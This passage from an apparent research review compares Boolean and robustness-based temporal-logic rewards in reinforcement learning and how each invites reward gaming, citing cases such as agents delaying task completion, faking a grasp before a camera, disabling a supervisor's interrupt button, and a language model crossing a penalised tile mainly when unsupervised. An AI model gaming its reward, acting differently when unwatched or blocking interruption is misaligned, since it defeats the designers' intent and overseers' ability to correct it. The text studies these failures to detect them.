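Supporters of quantitative rewards can reply that all these methods also require an automaton, a tube or a list of goals to relabel. Robustness needs only the formula and a scoring function for each atom. Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* that an agent can also use robustness to improve at its actual task before its first success, whereas HER produces successes at other tasks.

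The method calculates how a small change in each action would change the robustness of the whole run, then adjusts the policy accordingly. This wouldn't work with a Boolean score, which stays the same under almost every small change and so gives no indication of how to adjust the policy. The method trains 64 policies at once. Similar policies share improvements, while another term in the update pushes them apart so that they explore different solutions.

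The table shows success rates for three tasks with a simulated drone. In "Unlock", the drone must wait in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter another region within 2 seconds and then return home, without entering the other region too early. In "Random cue", a signal indicates which region the drone must first avoid and then occupy. The researchers used an AI coding tool to develop the dense rewards, which were hand-designed combinations of progress, bonuses and penalties.

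| Method | Unlock | Random cue | Ping-pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, 64 policies | 87.7% | 71.9% | 11.3% |
| Robustness, one policy | 0% | 68.6% | 4.0% |
| Dense reward, same method with 64 policies | 45.2% | 66.1% | 0% |
| Best of three standard algorithms with the dense reward | 0.02% | 74.3% | 0% |

With the same optimiser, robustness beat the dense reward on all three tasks, although results on "Unlock" varied a lot between seeds. But robustness alone was not enough, since a single policy never learned "Unlock". The method also needs a simulator accurate enough to show how each action affects the outcome. Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with reward machines or HER, so their results favour robustness over hand-designed rewards, but not over the alternatives in this section.

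### Whole-run robustness or distance to the next goal

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) provides a more direct test, because it varies the reward while keeping the agent's memory the same. The method turns a formula into subgoals with scheduled times. For "reach A and reach B within 160 steps", it might schedule A for step 35 and B for step 120. The agent observes the schedule, the time and its progress. Its reward combines a score for closeness to the current subgoal, bonuses for completing subgoals and the whole task, a penalty for entering forbidden regions, and, at the end, the robustness of the run.

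The table shows average success rates on ten tasks with a simple point robot, using seven seeds.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and penalty | 46.9% |
| Robustness, penalty and subgoal bonus | 49.8% |
| Robustness, penalty and closeness to the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| Full reward | 89.0% |

The agent did badly when robustness was its only reward, even though it had the memory it needed. This supports the view that one score for a whole run is a poor training signal, at least for algorithms that don't calculate how each action affects the score. But the largest gain came from another graded score, closeness to the current subgoal. It helped far more than the bonus for completed subgoals, a comparison missing from the CyclER experiments.

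The schedule probably exaggerates the difference. The agent earns the bonus for reaching A only if it is there at exactly step 35. Most automata accept a visit at any time before the deadline, so their subtask rewards are easier to find. Memory mattered as much as the reward. When the researchers removed the agent's record of progress and its clock but kept the closeness score, its success rate fell from 84.6% to 11.4%.

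Meng and colleagues also compared the full method with five others that used robustness as their training signal. On the point robot, the best of the five reached 84%, close to the full method's 88%. The gap was much larger for a simulated quadrotor and a four-legged robot, where the full method reached 86% and 62% and most of the others stayed below 10%, even though each baseline had ten attempts in testing and kept the one with the highest robustness, while the full method had one. The full method's main limitation is that it doesn't handle formulas with "or" or tasks that repeat forever.

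One of the five baselines adjusted its policy by calculating how each action affected robustness, as Zheng and colleagues do, but without a population of policies. It did well on a robot arm, much worse on the quadrotor, and failed completely on the four-legged robot. Meng and colleagues suspect that the simulator estimated these effects too inaccurately for a walking robot, which repeatedly makes and breaks contact with the ground.

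## Which unintended behaviours does each reward favour?

A Boolean reward gives every satisfying trajectory the same value, so an agent may settle on whichever one is easiest to find. A quantitative reward favours wide margins of satisfaction, even when these are unwanted. With either kind, if the agent receives reward at every step and success ends the episode, it can also collect more reward by delaying completion of the task.

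Most of these conclusions come from working out how much reward different behaviours would receive, not from observing trained agents. Trained agents can behave differently from what this analysis suggests. An agent may never discover the behaviour with the highest reward, or it may explore poorly and end up doing something odd that receives less reward than the intended behaviour would.

### Any success will do

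Designers often intend something stricter than the formula they write. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) proved that if every trajectory that satisfies a stricter formula also satisfies a weaker one, then any policy that satisfies the stricter formula with probability 1 is optimal under the Boolean rewards of both, since no policy can do better than probability 1.

When the designer intends the strong formula but writes the weak one, the Boolean reward gives the intended behaviour and a minimal success the same score. But if the intended behaviour succeeds 95% of the time and a minimal one always succeeds, the minimal one has the higher expected reward. Discounting also breaks the tie, in favour of whichever success comes sooner.

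Bacchiani also observed which successes agents settle on. In a version of Frozen Lake, the agent had to reach the goal, avoid the holes and, if it ever stepped on an "activation" square, visit a "reset" square afterwards. It could satisfy the last requirement by resetting or by never stepping on the activation square. The paper shows an eight-move route of each kind, and both earn the same task reward. Success without stepping on the activation square is called vacuous, because the reset requirement plays no part in it. A successful trajectory counts as vacuous if it would still satisfy the formula were resetting impossible.

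The experiment trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. The paper reports how each group's vacuity compares with the average of similarly successful agents. Assuming that each trained agent either always or never steps on the activation square in this deterministic grid, the published averages imply these counts:

| Reward | Successful agents | Agents that avoided the activation square |
|---|---|---|
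| The environment's own reward | 49 | 28 |
| Boolean reward for the formula | 50 | 44 |
| The same, with potential-based shaping | 50 | 24 |

The difference between the last two rows must come from how the agents learned rather than from their incentives, because the shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. One plausible reason is that an agent exploring at random under the plain Boolean reward gets no reward after stepping on the activation square unless it also happens to find the reset square. Its first rewards would then come mostly from routes that avoid both squares.

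Avoiding the square isn't gaming, and the designer may prefer it. But the agent's perfect satisfaction rate is no evidence that it will reset if something later forces it onto the square.

In other environments, the choice of reward made no difference. The formula for Taxi required a maintenance visit after a warning, and every agent avoided the warning. In an office where the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order, agents split about evenly between the two orders under all three rewards.

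Explicitly forbidding an unwanted behaviour in the formula can change what agents do. In one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, the agent can press a button that prevents a supervisor from interrupting it. Agents trained on the environment's own reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs. Bacchiani's formula forbade pressing it, and agents trained on the Boolean reward avoided it in all 50 runs, although they could then reach the goal only half the time.

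A second gridworld tests whether an agent behaves well when its supervisor is absent. Agents trained on the plain Boolean reward satisfied the formula only half the time, as did those trained on the environment's own reward, while agents trained on the shaped reward always satisfied it. The Boolean reward gave agents no incentive to violate the formula. They would have received more reward by complying, but they didn't learn to.

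### Margins nobody wanted

A quantitative reward gives successful behaviours different scores, favouring those that satisfy the formula by a larger margin. For example, a delivery robot might have to enter a circular room with a radius of 2 metres, where the atom "in the room" scores 2 minus the distance to the centre. The robot scores 0.1 if it stops just inside the door, 1.9 metres from the centre, and 2 if it drives to the middle. If people are standing in the middle and the formula doesn't mention them, the quantitative reward is still twenty times as high for driving in among them. A Boolean reward is 1 either way, and with discounting it favours stopping at the door.

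The example is derived, but the 2016 Q-learning experiments produced a harmless version of it, in which the robot trained on robustness went deeper into its target region than the task required. Taking the minimum limits the effect in a longer formula, because extra margin raises the reward only on the part with the lowest score. Designers also often want margin, for example around obstacles.

Rewarding margin can also encourage rough handling. In Li and colleagues' toaster task, which doesn't track the bread by design, the formula requires the gripper to stay closed until the arm reaches the slot and to stay open afterwards. The gripper's position runs from 0, fully closed, to 100. The atom "closed" is true below a threshold, so its score is the threshold minus the position. If the threshold were 40, a gentle grip at 35 would score 5 and a crushing one at 10 would score 30, before rescaling.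 Squeezing harder therefore raises the reward whenever this atom has the lowest score.

A Boolean reward would be the same for both grips, so it would neither encourage crushing nor prevent it. There is no sign that the real robot crushed anything, but Li and colleagues report success in all ten trials without describing the state of the bread.

An upper limit on grip force would help under both rewards. The Boolean reward would then accept any force between the two limits. The quantitative reward takes the smaller of the two margins, so it would favour a force midway between the limits, which is probably closer to what the designer wants. Margin is a good way to choose among behaviours that satisfy the formula when its atoms cover what matters.

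*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes temporal logic as a way researchers have addressed reward hacking, and Li and colleagues present it similarly. Temporal logic does address one cause, because a formula replaces hand-tuned weights, and bad weights can lead an agent to neglect part of a task. But a formula can't protect the bread if no atom mentions it, and the scoring functions introduce new choices that the designer can get wrong.

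### A reward for almost finishing

The published specification for Mountain Car contains a much stronger incentive. Adalat and Belardinelli score the car's position x as (x + 1.2)/1.7, which equals 1 at the flag (x = 0.5). The formula "eventually reach the goal" has a weight of 50, so at every step the quantitative monitor gives a reward of 50 times the highest score so far.

| Situation | Highest score so far | Reward from this formula |
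|---|---|---|
| The car sits at its usual start, x = −0.5 | 0.41 | 20.6 per step |
| The car has been as far as x = 0.415 | 0.95 | 47.5 per step |
| The car reaches the flag | 1 | 50, and the episode ends |

A car that has covered 95% of the distance therefore loses money by finishing. It doesn't even have to stay near the flag, because the monitor remembers the highest score. It can roll back into the valley and go on collecting 47.5 per step. Two steps of waiting pay more than reaching the flag, and 80 steps pay 3,800. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, those 80 steps are worth

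47.5 × (1 − 0.99⁸⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 2,600.

The most profitable plan is to get close quickly, wait, and touch the flag on the last step.

This derivation assumes that the code follows the printed specification. It also assumes that 80 steps remain, because the paper gives no step limit for this environment. It leaves out the specification's second formula, which gives up to 25 per step for the car's highest speed score so far and further increases the advantage of waiting.

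The Boolean monitor creates no such incentive. It gives no reward until the car reaches the flag and then a single reward of 50, so waiting adds no reward and discounting favours an early arrival.

Adalat and Belardinelli don't report whether their agents delayed finishing, and the completion scores don't show whether they did. Few episodes can have ended at the flag under any of the three rewards, even the environment's own, which gives agents no reason to wait. The agents may have struggled to climb the hill.

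The Acrobot results suggest that agents don't always act on this incentive. Acrobot's quantitative specification also gives a reward of 50 times the highest score so far at every step, and the episode ends when the free end reaches the target height. Yet the agent's completion score averaged 95%. The paper doesn't define this score for Acrobot, but if it is the height at the last step, most episodes must have ended at or near the target, though they may have ended late. Perhaps an agent that swings hard enough to get a good score tends to overshoot the target anyway.

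A Boolean reward can create the same problem. In Island Navigation, where both monitors use Boolean atoms, each step on dry land adds 100 to the reward, reaching the goal adds another 50 and ends the episode, and every step subtracts 1. Finishing now gives a return of 149. Taking two more dry steps gives 99 + 0.9 × 99 ≈ 188 with the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, even if the agent receives no reward afterwards. This incentive to delay finishing could help explain why agents trained with the monitors scored lower there than agents trained on the environment's own reward, though slow learning could also contribute.

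In both environments, the unintended behaviour therefore arises because the agent receives reward at every step and finishing ends that reward. Quantitative rewards make the problem worse for "eventually" formulas, because the agent can start collecting reward before it has succeeded.

### Distance scores near a cliff

Distance scores can also draw an agent towards danger. Adalat and Belardinelli think this is why graded distances didn't help in Cliff Walking, where the agent has to reach a goal in the bottom right corner of a grid without falling off the cliff along the bottom edge. They considered both the plain grid distance and the length of the shortest route around obstacles.

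The paper doesn't show where the agents went, so its explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the map. Squares close to the goal score highly, and some of the closest are beside the cliff. Measuring distance along the route around obstacles doesn't solve this, because the shortest safe route also runs along the edge, where a single random move can end the episode.

The incentive to wait may also have contributed. The formula in the published specification gives the latest score as a reward at every step, so with a graded atom, an agent would receive almost as much reward per step for standing next to the goal as for reaching it. Neither problem affects the published scores, because both monitors there use Boolean atoms.

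### Temporal Behavior Trees

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) removes the reward for waiting by rewarding changes in robustness instead of its level. Its tasks are trees with STL formulas at the leaves, such as "reach the red square". Each inner node requires the agent to carry out two tasks in sequence, satisfy at least M of several at once, or satisfy any one of them. A task like "reach S, then at least three of these five targets" needs only a few nodes, whereas the equivalent formula in linear temporal logic must list the combinations.

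The main part of the reward at step t is

α × (γₛΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

where Φₜ is the robustness of the run so far, α is 5 and γₛ is 1 in the main experiments. Under this rule, a car waiting at 95% of the way to the flag would earn nothing, and reaching the flag would earn the last 5%. Without discounting, the rewards add up to 5 times the difference between final and initial robustness. The preference for margin therefore remains, and the researchers note that risky policies can still outscore safe ones in random environments.

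Rewarding changes in robustness creates a new problem after a safety violation. The robustness of "always avoid the hazard" is the lowest score so far, so once the robot has entered the hazard, nothing it does can raise that score. If that score is also the lowest among all the task's requirements, the robot receives zero reward whether it leaves the hazard or stays, and it can enter again without penalty as long as it goes no deeper than before.

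To fix this, the researchers penalise each step spent in violation by 0.5 times the current shortfall. Leaving the hazard is now worthwhile, but entering it can still be worthwhile too. The following example uses the published settings for a robot that must come within 0.5 of a target and stay more than 0.5 from a hazard. It starts 6 from the target, with a robustness of −5.5.

| Run | Final robustness | Penalty | Total reward |
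|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target safely | 0.3 | 0 | 29 |
| Reaches the target after three steps in the hazard, each 0.3 too close | −0.3 | 0.45 | 25.55 |
| Stays safe but stops 2 from the target | −1.5 | 0 | 20 |

A careful policy that reaches the target 60% of the time and otherwise stops short earns an average reward of 25.4. A reckless policy that always cuts through the hazard earns 25.55, although it never satisfies the task. This ranking is calculated without the learning algorithm's own discounting. The paper's guarantee that the best policies satisfy the task applies only to deterministic environments, where the careful policy's outcome would not be uncertain.

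The experiments support the need for the penalty. On a continuous task like the one in the example, agents satisfied the specification in 64% of test episodes with the full method and in none without the penalty. The success rate was 20% with a penalty one-fifth as large and 72% with one twice as large. In a similar grid task, removing the penalty changed nothing, because a collision ended the episode before the agent could register a violation.

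The researchers also checked which leaf was weakest in each agent's test runs. Eight of the 20 agents satisfied the continuous task at least 90% of the time. For each of the other 12, hazard avoidance was most often the weakest leaf. The reward may have made it worthwhile to cut through the hazard, but clumsy steering would produce the same pattern.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner closed one loophole before training any agents. The original trees, designed for monitoring existing systems, had a node that accepted up to n repetitions of a behaviour, so an agent could satisfy "patrol up to five times" with hardly any patrolling. Neither Boolean nor quantitative semantics would have prevented this, because the specification allowed it. They replaced the node with one that requires a fixed number of repetitions. The new node splits the run into that many segments in the most favourable way and takes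 the score of the weakest segment, so one excellent lap can't make up for a missing one.

The full method also trains the agent on small subtrees first and adds the rest as the agent succeeds. The table compares this method with other rewards by the share of test episodes that satisfied the task. Each figure is an average over 20 agents trained with PPO for 2 million steps.

| Method | Red, then blue | Three rounds of red, then blue | Reach and avoid, grid | Reach and avoid, continuous |
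|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 99% | 85% | 64% |
| Robustness shaping without the curriculum | 100% | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| Boolean reward for completing the task | 2% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Reward from a Büchi automaton | 95% | 40% | 45% | 14% |

Agents trained with robustness shaping alone solved the two tasks without a hazard. In the continuous task with a hazard, they never succeeded, while agents trained with the Büchi automaton's reward sometimes did. The penalty and the curriculum both affected success in that task. Agents with the full reward but no curriculum reached a 37% success rate.

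The researchers' formula for the total reward describes what PPO optimises only if γₛ equals PPO's discount factor of 0.995. With that value, however, the success rate on the continuous task fell from 64% to 0%, possibly because discounting over a 300-step episode shrinks the final robustness to about a fifth of its value but barely reduces penalties early in the episode. Agents may then learn to avoid both the hazard and the target.

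### Documented cases of gaming

In the temporal logic experiments, the closest to a documented case of a reward favouring unintended behaviour is the cart-pole agents that settled near region A instead of moving on to B. They were stuck at a local optimum, since completing the task would have earned them far more reward. Graded rewards did not cause this, because the reward machine gave fixed amounts.

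Ordinary rewards have produced more striking examples. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, many of them first-hand. Two come from a StarCraft II benchmark in which a team of agents has to defeat an enemy army. They show agents gaming both a dense reward and a sparse one.

With the dense reward, agents earned points for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units regenerate their shields, so the agents let them recover and then attacked again instead of killing them. A robustness reward would probably not have encouraged this, because the score for "eventually the enemy's strength is zero" depends on the lowest strength so far. Damaging the same shield twice therefore earns nothing extra if the reward depends only on the final score or on changes in it. The dense reward allowed the exploit because it added up damage, much as the racing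 game gave the boat points each time it hit the same blocks.

Without the extra rewards for damage, the agents found another exploit. They left the area where the researchers' software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle. Agents that did this would receive the full Boolean reward for "eventually win". They would also receive the full quantitative reward, because the built-in AI did damage the enemy. The researchers solved the problem by changing what happened at the boundary.

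In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels of the dungeon and killed monsters repeatedly. The game's aim is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface, but success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for this has nothing to learn from. Researchers instead used a score that gave credit for repeated kills without limit. A reward machine that gives a reward once for each new level would remove the incentive to keep killing monsters in the early levels.

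Other cases involve atoms that do not match the true state of the world. In one experiment, people judged from video whether a robot claw was grasping an object. The robot learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. An "object grasped" atom based on the same camera view would have the same weakness under either semantics, and the quantitative version might reward a more convincing illusion. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

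In an early version of a hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no edge, so the hiding agents picked up a wall and ran away from the seekers forever. This behaviour would satisfy the formula "always stay hidden", and a distance-based score for that formula would favour running even farther. The researchers added walls around the area and a penalty for leaving it.

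## Could these experiments have detected gaming?

Most of these experiments could not have detected gaming because they scored agents by the same formula used to train them. An agent that satisfied the formula in a way the designer did not intend would have counted as a success. The small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that temporal logic rewards are hard to game.

### What each score can register

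Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that "reach q, then reach p" could describe a quadcopter that flies to q, takes a photograph and returns to its owner at p. The formula doesn't mention the photograph, so a quadcopter that passes q too fast to take one and then reaches p still satisfies it, and the flight counts as a success in the satisfaction probability. They report that SPECTRL solved every task at least 97% of the time, but this rate doesn't measure how often a robot did what its user wanted.

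Robustness has the same limitation because it depends on how close the quadcopter comes to q and p. A fast flight through the centre of q can outscore a slow one that stops near the edge and takes the picture. Using robustness as both the training reward and the evaluation score also gives an advantage to the agents trained on it, as in Li and colleagues' learning curves.

Satisfaction probability can still reveal a mismatch between the numerical reward and the formula. For example, DiRL's shaped edge rewards can favour a route through an obstacle that the formula forbids. An agent that exploited this would have a high reward and a low satisfaction probability, while an agent that had learned nothing would score low on both. The learning curves for SPECTRL and *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* show satisfaction but not the training reward, so a poor result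 could mean that the agent exploited the reward or that it learned nothing.

### Scores that the agent never sees

A score must measure something the reward leaves out to detect an agent that satisfies only the letter of its task. Each environment in Leike and colleagues' AI Safety Gridworlds has a visible reward R and a hidden performance function R\*. In the specification problems, R\* differs from R, as it would if a designer had written an incomplete reward. In the robustness problems (a name unrelated to the robustness of a formula), R and R\* are identical, and the agent has to cope with difficulties such as a changed map.

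Two of the specification problems test reward gaming. In the boat race, the agent earns a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while R\* measures its progress around the track. Moving back and forth over one arrow tile earns as much as racing but makes no progress. In the tomato garden, the agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, while R\* counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered. Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms, and both learned to exploit both loopholes.

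Researchers still use this separation, though mostly outside temporal logic. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text so that language models could act in them. In the boat race, the larger models they trained on R ended with a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. A model they had not trained on the task drove proper laps and averaged a reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48, so the rewards alone would barely distinguish the two behaviours.

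A well-designed hidden score can also show how often an agent misbehaves. In another environment, R subtracts 30 points for crossing a shortcut tile only if a supervisor is present, as one is in half of all episodes. The hidden score R\* subtracts the 30 points either way. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on R and 13.39 on R\*, a difference of 14.7. If it crossed the tile at most once per episode, it did so unsupervised in 14.7/30 = 49% of all episodes, which is nearly every episode without a supervisor.

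A hidden score can also mislead. One model scored 41 on R\*, about the maximum, in an environment that tests whether agents resist being switched off. Çağatan and Zhao examined its trajectories and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. In Island Navigation, R and R\* are identical, so no gap between them can appear. The smaller trained models scored low there, but only their trajectories showed that they were heading straight for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Drowning ended the episode and spared them the penalty for further steps, so training reinforced the mistake.

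*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also uses both scores, in five of the gridworlds. In one environment where R and R\* were originally equal, it changes R\* so that they differ. The agent there can earn 5 points by picking up an item that makes 90% of its later actions random, and the new R\* takes those points away.

Adalat and Belardinelli modelled their hidden completion score on R\*, but the score often uses the same atoms as the reward, so the two aren't independent. Their choice of gridworlds also left little gaming to detect. They omitted the boat race and the tomato garden. Of the three gridworlds they used, Island Navigation by design has no gap between the reward and R\*, and their Sokoban formulas already penalise the side effect.

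Their score also covers only the last step of an episode. A Mountain Car agent that collected reward near the flag for 80 steps and touched it at the last moment would score 100%, the same as an agent that drove straight there.

### How the main studies were designed

In the table, a score counts as independent only if it measures something the training formula omits. Behaviour counts as inspected only if the researchers report checking trajectories for ways of succeeding that the main score would miss. "Varied" means the researchers deliberately changed the shaping.

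| Study | Reward arms | Memory matched | Shaping matched | Independent score | Training runs per arm | Behaviour inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Boolean, robustness | yes | yes | no | 1 | no |
| Jothimurugan and colleagues (SPECTRL) | graded, robustness, constrained | shaped and unshaped arms only | varied | no | 5 | no |
| *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (DiRL) | continuous only | except TLTL | no | no | 10 or 5 | no |
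| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Boolean, two potentials, robustness | except robustness | varied | no | 5 | no |
| Adalat and Belardinelli | Boolean, quantitative, environment's own | no | often not | rarely | 500 or 10 | no |
| Meng and colleagues (reward comparison) | five mixtures with robustness | yes | varied | no | 7 | no |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | Boolean, graded, robustness | first two arms only | yes | no | 5 | no |
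| Bacchiani | Boolean, shaped Boolean, environment's own | Boolean arms | varied | yes | 50 | yes |

Only Bacchiani's study both used an independent score and inspected agents' behaviour, recording whether they reset or simply avoided the activation square. But it had no quantitative arm, so it can't show whether quantitative rewards make gaming more or less common.

Two studies outside the table made partial progress towards detecting gaming. Shah and colleagues counted visits to an accepting state of an automaton, but the automaton was derived from the training formula. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner identified the weakest part of each agent's performance, which helps explain failures but can't reveal a requirement missing from the task.

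### What a few clean runs can rule out

Suppose researchers inspect n separately trained agents and find no gaming. If training produces a gaming agent with probability p, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the gaming rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, none with gaming | Upper bound on the gaming rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
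| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

Five clean training runs are therefore compatible with a reward that leads to gaming almost half the time. The 500 tests that Jones and colleagues ran on each policy count as only one run here, because they all test the same agent. The SPECTRL curves leave out the best and worst of five runs, so they are less informative than that number suggests. The missing best run matters most if gaming raises an agent's score, because it is then the run most worth inspecting.

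The bounds assume that the researchers would recognise gaming in every run where it occurred. If their measurement detects only a fraction s of the gamed runs, the upper bound has to be divided by s. With 500 runs and s at 1%, it rises from 0.6% to 60%. If s is zero, there is no bound, because every run would look clean even if every agent were gaming. A completion score taken at the last step cannot detect agents that delay finishing, so s is zero for delay, and we learn no more about it from 500 runs per arm than from five.

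Averages can hide gaming even when it lowers the score. If 5% of runs scored 0 and the rest scored 76%, the mean would fall by about 4 points, which would look much like slightly slower learning.

Researchers may also notice odd behaviour and leave it out of their papers. Dharna and colleagues write that accounts of such behaviour mostly circulate informally, and 16 of their 26 cases had not been documented before.

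### A test that could detect it

A better experiment would vary only the reward. All agents would use the same automaton and the same type of policy. They would observe the environment, the automaton's state and the same registers, and would train with the same algorithm for the same number of steps.

| Arm | Reward |
|---|---|
| Boolean | 1 for satisfying the formula, 0 otherwise |
| Graded among failures only | 1 for any success, robustness for a failure |
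| Graded throughout | robustness |
| Potential-based | the Boolean reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ set to 0 at the end of every episode |

Comparing the Boolean arm with the arm that grades only failures would show the effect of grading failures. Comparing the arm that grades only failures with the arm that grades throughout would show the effect of grading successes, provided that rewards for success had a similar scale in both. The potential-based arm gives agents guidance without changing which policies are best. If its agents learned as quickly as those trained on graded rewards but gamed less, the graded rewards' incentives would be the likely cause of the extra gaming.

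The formulas should have known gaps between their wording and the designer's intention, and these gaps shouldn't all disadvantage the same reward. If people stood in the middle of a room, robustness would favour moving towards them, because it favours going deep into the room. A requirement that agents can satisfy vacuously, like Bacchiani's reset rule, might catch more agents trained on the plain Boolean reward. The quadcopter's missing photograph could catch agents trained on either reward, since discounting discourages stopping and robustness rewards only closeness.

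The experiment would also need a formula with no known gap, to measure ordinary learning, and a case where gaming is almost certain, such as the boat race with its original reward. If the researchers' method failed to flag agents going back and forth over one tile in that race, finding no gaming elsewhere would be weak evidence that none occurred.

Before training, the researchers would write down what counts as the intended behaviour. People who didn't know which reward an agent had received would then judge a sample of trajectories from every run, with a hidden score as a cross-check. A run would count as gamed if the agent earned a high reward without doing what the designer intended, and as a failure to learn if the agent earned a low reward.

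Five runs per arm would be too few. If no agent gamed in one arm, at least four of the five in another would have to game for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% gaming rate from a 20% rate would require about 75 runs per arm. That many runs is practical on small grids, where Adalat and Belardinelli trained 500 agents for each reward.

### The closest published experiments

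No study in the table has all of these features, but several have some. The rewards in Bozkurt and colleagues' study come closest, because the Boolean and graded machines share an automaton and a learning algorithm. However, the grading mainly distinguishes one success from another, and they judged every agent by the training formula. They also set negative robustness scores to zero before averaging, so their robustness curves don't show how badly runs failed.

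Balakrishnan and colleagues compared a Boolean reward with potential-based rewards on a shared automaton, though their potential was not always zero at the end of an episode. They too measured only satisfaction of the formula used in training.

Bacchiani's Frozen Lake experiment already has a Boolean arm, a potential-based arm, a known gap and 50 agents per reward. Adding the two graded arms, with distance to the goal and to the reset square as scores, would probably be the easiest way to begin. The grid is small and deterministic, and a program can check whether an agent stepped on the activation square, so this first version would hardly need human judges.
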